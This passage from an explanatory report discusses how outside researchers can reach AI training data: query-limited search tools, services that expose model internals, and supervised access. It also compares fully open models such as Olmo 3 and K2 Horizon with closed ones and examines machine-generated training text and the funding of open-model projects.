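The tool would need limits, because even one that returns only counts can leak text. In the nine-word corpus used earlier to explain the index, someone who knows the phrase "the king saw" can try adding different words until one, "the", gives a count above zero, then repeat the process with the longer phrase. With enough searches, they could recover the rest of the document. A developer could limit the number of searches or hide counts below some minimum. Hiding low counts would also conceal a test question that occurs only once, which may be what a researcher is looking for. Even without these limits, the search would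 miss paraphrases.

#### Services that expose a model's internals

The National Deep Inference Fabric, funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers study open-weight models too large for their own computers. A researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or change, and the service runs it on the model. Michaelov and colleagues say that access is free and that a European counterpart, eDIF, does the same. A student with a laptop can use the service to trace a model's circuits, but not to find out which training documents produced them.

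A company could in principle give researchers access to a closed model's internal states without releasing the weights. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does this. Such access would help researchers explain how the strongest models compute their answers, but questions about training data would remain open.

#### Supervised access

A developer can also let chosen outsiders work with the real data while keeping control of it. In the best-documented example, from the OpenAI lawsuit, OpenAI gave the publishers' experts two virtual machines in 2024 to search its training data. After more than 150 hours of work, the experts learned that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or file names, and blamed a change the publishers had requested. The publishers said they had to redo much of the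 work.

Researchers would depend on the developer in the same way, but would have no judge to appeal to. They would need a written right to publish unwelcome results, and a fixed copy of the corpus so that a second team could repeat the search. Even then, most readers would have to take the findings on trust. Researchers would need the developer's own chips to run influence functions, and few companies are likely to retrain a large model at an outsider's request.

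Developers might be more willing to grant smaller requests. Researchers could send a developer 1,000 texts and ask which of them were in the training data. The developer would reveal nothing else about the corpus, and the answers would let outsiders measure how often their membership tests are wrong on that model. Someone, perhaps an auditor with access to the corpus, would still have to check that the developer answered honestly.

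## Which fully open models exist, and do findings from them carry over to the strongest systems?

Researchers can search published training data without the developer's permission, but few developers publish it. Xu and colleagues, who build Apertus, describe fully open models as increasingly rare because models have become more complex and expensive to develop. Developers that claim full openness have released rather different things.

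Some of the models below are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each token passes through only some of the components. K2 Horizon's largest model, for example, has 375 billion weights but uses 23 billion for each token. It therefore takes much less computation to run than a dense model of the same size, which uses all its weights for every token.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Date | What the developer released |
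|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 7 and 32 billion | November 2025 | Weights, data for every stage, code, logs and checkpoints |
| Marin | An open project begun at Stanford | 8 and 32 billion | 2025 | Weights, checkpoints, data, code and public records of experiments |
| Apertus 1.5 | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS | 8 and 70 billion | 2026 | Weights, checkpoints, code, a list of downloadable datasets, post-training examples and preference pairs |
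| Instella-MoE | AMD | 16 billion (2.8 billion per token) | 2026 | Weights from six stages, code, settings and data mixtures |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), Abu Dhabi | Six models, 0.9 to 375 billion | September 2026 | Weights, 380 checkpoints, pretraining data, code and logs, but only the programs that produce the later data |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 2026 | Weights, training recipes and the data that NVIDIA may redistribute |

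### Do the releases match the claims?

K2 Horizon's developer describes it as the largest fully open release in AI history, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters on launch day that the release included training data and intermediate checkpoints, CNA reported. But when Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, tried the links to the training data the next day, they returned an access error. The model card for the largest model still said that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released".

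IFM has since delivered most of this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), its technical report from November, links to 17 code repositories, logs of 58 training runs, and five pretraining datasets totaling 21.6 terabytes. IFM still hasn't released the text used in mid-training and post-training. It says that others can regenerate this text with the released programs, but many of the programs rely on a language model's output, so a second run would produce different text. The largest model's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, so outsiders can't search a substantial part of its training data.

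The checkpoints are also sparse. The 7-billion-weight model has 70. Even if they all came from pretraining, which used about 22 trillion tokens, they would be over 300 billion tokens apart on average. Unless IFM saved several very early, researchers can't use them to watch induction heads form.

Instella-MoE has a similar limitation. *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, by Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), lists one checkpoint for each of six stages. Researchers can therefore compare the model before and after preference tuning, but they can't see how it changed during 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining.

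Apertus 1.5 asks users to accept a usage policy before they download the weights. Its developers have published the preference pairs and the larger pool of graded answers they used to build them. Version 1.5 continues the training of Apertus 1.0, which had already processed 15 trillion tokens, so anyone tracing one of version 1.5's abilities has to search the data from both versions.

NVIDIA has published large datasets, and IFM used one of them in its own search index. But NVIDIA doesn't release data it has no right to redistribute, and IFM classifies Nemotron 3 Ultra as an open-weight model. That category seems right for research that depends on having the whole corpus.

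### How far behind are they?

IFM's model card *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* compares the largest K2 Horizon model with open-weight and closed models. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer.

| Model | Access | Humanity's Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
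|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | Fully open, except for its later data | 32.0% | 70.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Weights and part of the data | 28.4% | 53.9% |
| Inkling | Open-weight | 31.9% | 55.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Open-weight | 39.0% | 65.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 41.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 38.5% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 39.5% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 41.3% | 80.5% |

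On the exam, K2 Horizon scored about 9 points below both the best open-weight model and the best closed model in the table, which had almost the same score. It compares better with the other models on Toolathlon Verified, a test of using software tools. It scored 65.3% there, ahead of GLM 5.2 (59.9%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (64.8%) but behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. IFM chose the tests and the competitors, but where possible it took the other models' scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

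K2 Horizon scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports, so the 47 isn't comparable with current scores.

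The table also understates the distance to the strongest systems. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on the day K2 Horizon came out, and newer models have followed. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 70% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, according to its developer's figures in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scores 74.2% with tools, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). K2 Horizon scored its 32% without tools, so these scores exaggerate the difference in ability. Still, the gap between fully open and open-weight models now seems larger than the gap between open-weight and closed ones.

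The gap between fully open and open-weight models nearly disappears among small models. Across AMD's tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat, the final Instella-MoE averaged 73.2 and the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think averaged 72.0. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 70.5 and 69.7. Qwen is smaller than Olmo, so their scores don't compare models of equal size.

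### Would the strongest models work the same way?

Researchers have done most of their controlled experiments on models with 7 billion weights or fewer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion, nearly 90 times as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train the strongest systems on long tasks that involve tools. A small model may rely on a shortcut because it lacks the capacity for a better method, and a large model might never use that shortcut. Researchers who explained how the small model works would then have learned little about the large one.

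Findings may carry over because models with similar designs, trained to predict similar text, may learn the same solutions to the same problems. The best evidence is induction heads, which researchers have found in models of many sizes and designs. The two steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin appeared in one of Anthropic's closed models as well as in Llama. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits for simple tasks formed after similar amounts of training in small and larger Pythia models.

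The K2 Horizon models add some evidence at a more modern scale. IFM trained four of them, with between 3.7 and 36 billion weights, on the same 22 trillion tokens, and adjusted the training settings to suit each size. Their loss curves were nearly identical once rescaled, which suggests that the overall course of training is predictable from one size to the next. This is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and models with similar averages can give different answers, as in the PolyPythias runs.

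The smallest and largest models in the family also had sudden drops in test scores. Partway through the first stage of mid-training, the 3.7-billion-weight model's score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and by about 15 on GSM8K. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint that IFM tested, and the training loss showed no spike. The 375-billion-weight model had similar drops on other tests, in a later stage. IFM gives no cause. The model may have briefly lost the expected answer format rather than the underlying ability. Researchers could check this by probing the released checkpoints, if one falls close enough to the drop.

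#### Findings that changed with size

Small models can mislead researchers about which training data will work best in large ones. IFM compared three data mixes and predicted, from curves fitted to small models, that the mix that worked best at 1.5 billion weights would probably be the worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and chat-style examples helped small models quickly but then stopped adding much, while ordinary web text became more valuable as models grew. IFM did not confirm the reversal by comparing finished large models, and the predicted difference between the best and worst mix was only about two points. In the DataDecide experiments, such curves did no better than a simple ranking, though those experiments stopped at 1 billion weights.

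Long training on tasks with many steps also affected small models differently, making the 3.7- and 7-billion-weight models prone to repeating themselves in loops. IFM therefore added a short stage of preference tuning that used the models' own loops as examples of answers to avoid. In the 0.9-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning on mathematics led to *entropy collapse*, where a model's answers become so alike that there is little difference between them to reward. The team avoided this by alternating mathematics with coding. A researcher who studied reinforcement learning only in the smallest model might spend months on a problem that larger models don't have.

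The opposite case matters more for safety, because a behaviour that appears only in large models after long reinforcement learning can't be studied in small ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, smaller models failed to retain rare tasks that larger models learned, which is one way this could happen. K2 Horizon doesn't provide a clean test, because a difference between its finished models could come from size or from post-training. The largest model went through separate reinforcement learning for five kinds of work, such as web search and scientific reasoning, and the team merged the five resulting models into one. The smaller models followed different recipes. A better experiment would use IFM's released training program to apply one recipe to the checkpoints from the end of mid-training at several sizes. Few universities could include the largest model, since IFM's tested setup needs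 eight Nvidia H200 chips just to run it.

Methods that trace behaviour in dense models may also miss part of what preference tuning does to mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the strongest open-weight models. Training a mixture-of-experts model can change which experts handle a token as well as what each expert does, whereas a dense model such as OLMo 2 has no experts to choose between. Liu and colleagues took steps to limit changes in which experts handle a token during preference tuning of Instella-MoE.

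#### Small models have become more useful to study

Abilities that once required a very large model now appear in much smaller ones. After mid-training, K2 Horizon's 3.7-billion-weight model scored 88.2% on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, close to the 32-billion-weight model's 92.2%. The 0.9-billion-weight model scored only 12.3%, but it had trained on less than a quarter as many tokens, so size may not be the only reason. Researchers can now study how a model learns contest mathematics without using a very large one, but they need to check whether the small model reached its score in the same way as the large one.

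Some kinds of findings probably carry over better than others. Simple mechanisms that help predict nearly all text, such as copying a repeated phrase, seem likely to exist in the strongest systems. Claims about the best data mix, or about what reinforcement learning does to a model, need new evidence at each model size. Outsiders can at least test whether a closed model behaves as an explanation predicts. For example, if language models guess from the ending of a drug's name when the name was rare in training, a closed model should make more errors of this kind on drugs that are rare on the public web. Finding this pattern wouldn't prove that the mechanism is the same, but its absence would be a good reason to doubt it.

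### Text written by models with secret data

Even a fully published corpus can contain text of unknown origin. Benjamin Recht, who writes the newsletter argmin, pointed out in July 2026 that Ai2 used other developers' models to prepare Olmo's data. One of Olmo's mathematics collections consists of web pages selected with labels from Llama. Qwen generated some of the mathematics text for later stages, and GPT-4 generated some of the reasoning examples. Recht considers the Llama labels compatible with an open corpus because anyone can download the selected pages, but he asks whether a model is still fully open if part of its training text was written by another model whose own corpus is secret.

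K2 Horizon relies far more heavily on machine-generated text, which makes up roughly 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens (about 45%) in its main pretraining corpus. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote much of this text. Qwen wrote 800 billion tokens of solutions to mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS rewrote these as 566 billion tokens of study guides and 1.5 trillion tokens of dialogues. IFM didn't check most of the solutions, reasoning that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of valid steps.

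The data contains quirks of the models that wrote it. When GPT-OSS generated programming exercises, it ended 73% of them with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. IFM deleted these endings, but a slight preference for one method of proof or one view of a historical event would be much harder to notice.

This weakens some claims about where a model's behaviour came from, but not others.

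| Claim about a fully open model | Effect of machine-generated text |
|---|---|
| It trained on this sentence 40 times. | None, because a search covers whatever text is in the corpus |
| These examples caused this habit. | The examples may be the immediate cause, but the habit may have started in the private data of the model that wrote them |
| It never saw this test question, so it must have solved it. | Weaker, because the other model may have memorised the question and written it out in new words |
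| People write about this drug often, so the model knows it well. | Weaker, because the count partly reflects what the other model tends to write |

Leaked test questions are a particular concern for mathematics. Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 questions from memory, and both Ai2 and IFM have used models from the Qwen family to write mathematics text. Leaked questions may have entered the new corpora as paraphrases, which filters often miss, though this has not been established. Researchers can search the published text for such paraphrases, but they can't tell whether a match came from Qwen's memory or from a problem it was given to solve.

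Retraining experiments hold up better, because if a model loses an ability when researchers remove a set of documents, those documents mattered, whoever wrote them. Researchers could also use IFM's published programs to regenerate part of the data with Olmo 3, then train a small model on each version and compare the two. That would show how much the choice of generating model matters, though not where the original model's habits came from. Pythia has an advantage here because its corpus dates from 2020, before machine-written text was common on the web.

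### Who keeps these projects going?

Only a handful of organisations produce fully open models, so the supply can change quickly. In March 2026 Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the Olmo project, for its advanced AI team. Hajishirzi had also been leading a $152 million project with Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* links the departures to a change in Ai2's funding. Ai2's founder, Paul Allen, and later his estate had paid for it. Its main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions, which favours applied AI over expensive work on large models. The foundation is also replacing annual funding with funding based on proposals from Ai2.

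Ai2 has continued to release open models. Olmicro, its successor to Pythia, was the first of four releases planned for the week of 30 November 2026. The others are agents for research and web navigation, and a model that works with images as well as text. Ai2 says its commitment to accessible research hasn't changed. Olmicro's largest model is less than a tenth the size of the larger Olmo 3, so it suits controlled experiments but not studies of abilities that need a bigger model. Its size is consistent with a tighter budget, but Ai2 presents it as a deliberate choice.

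Other sponsors fund open models for their own reasons. IFM belongs to Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and K2 Horizon is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a centre for AI. Swiss public institutions build Apertus as an alternative to depending on a few companies. AMD promotes its chips by training Instella-MoE entirely on them, and NVIDIA similarly benefits from models that run well on its hardware. Because the sponsors' reasons differ, the projects are less likely to all stop at once, but any sponsor could decide that full openness no longer serves its purpose.

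Losing experienced staff may do as much damage as losing money. During pretraining of the largest K2 Horizon model, the loss kept jumping near the same point, and the team's software restarted the run from one checkpoint more than forty times. Training got past that point only after the run restarted from a checkpoint 500 steps earlier. IFM has published an account of this that other teams can learn from, but engineers never write down much of this kind of knowledge, and a team loses it when they leave.
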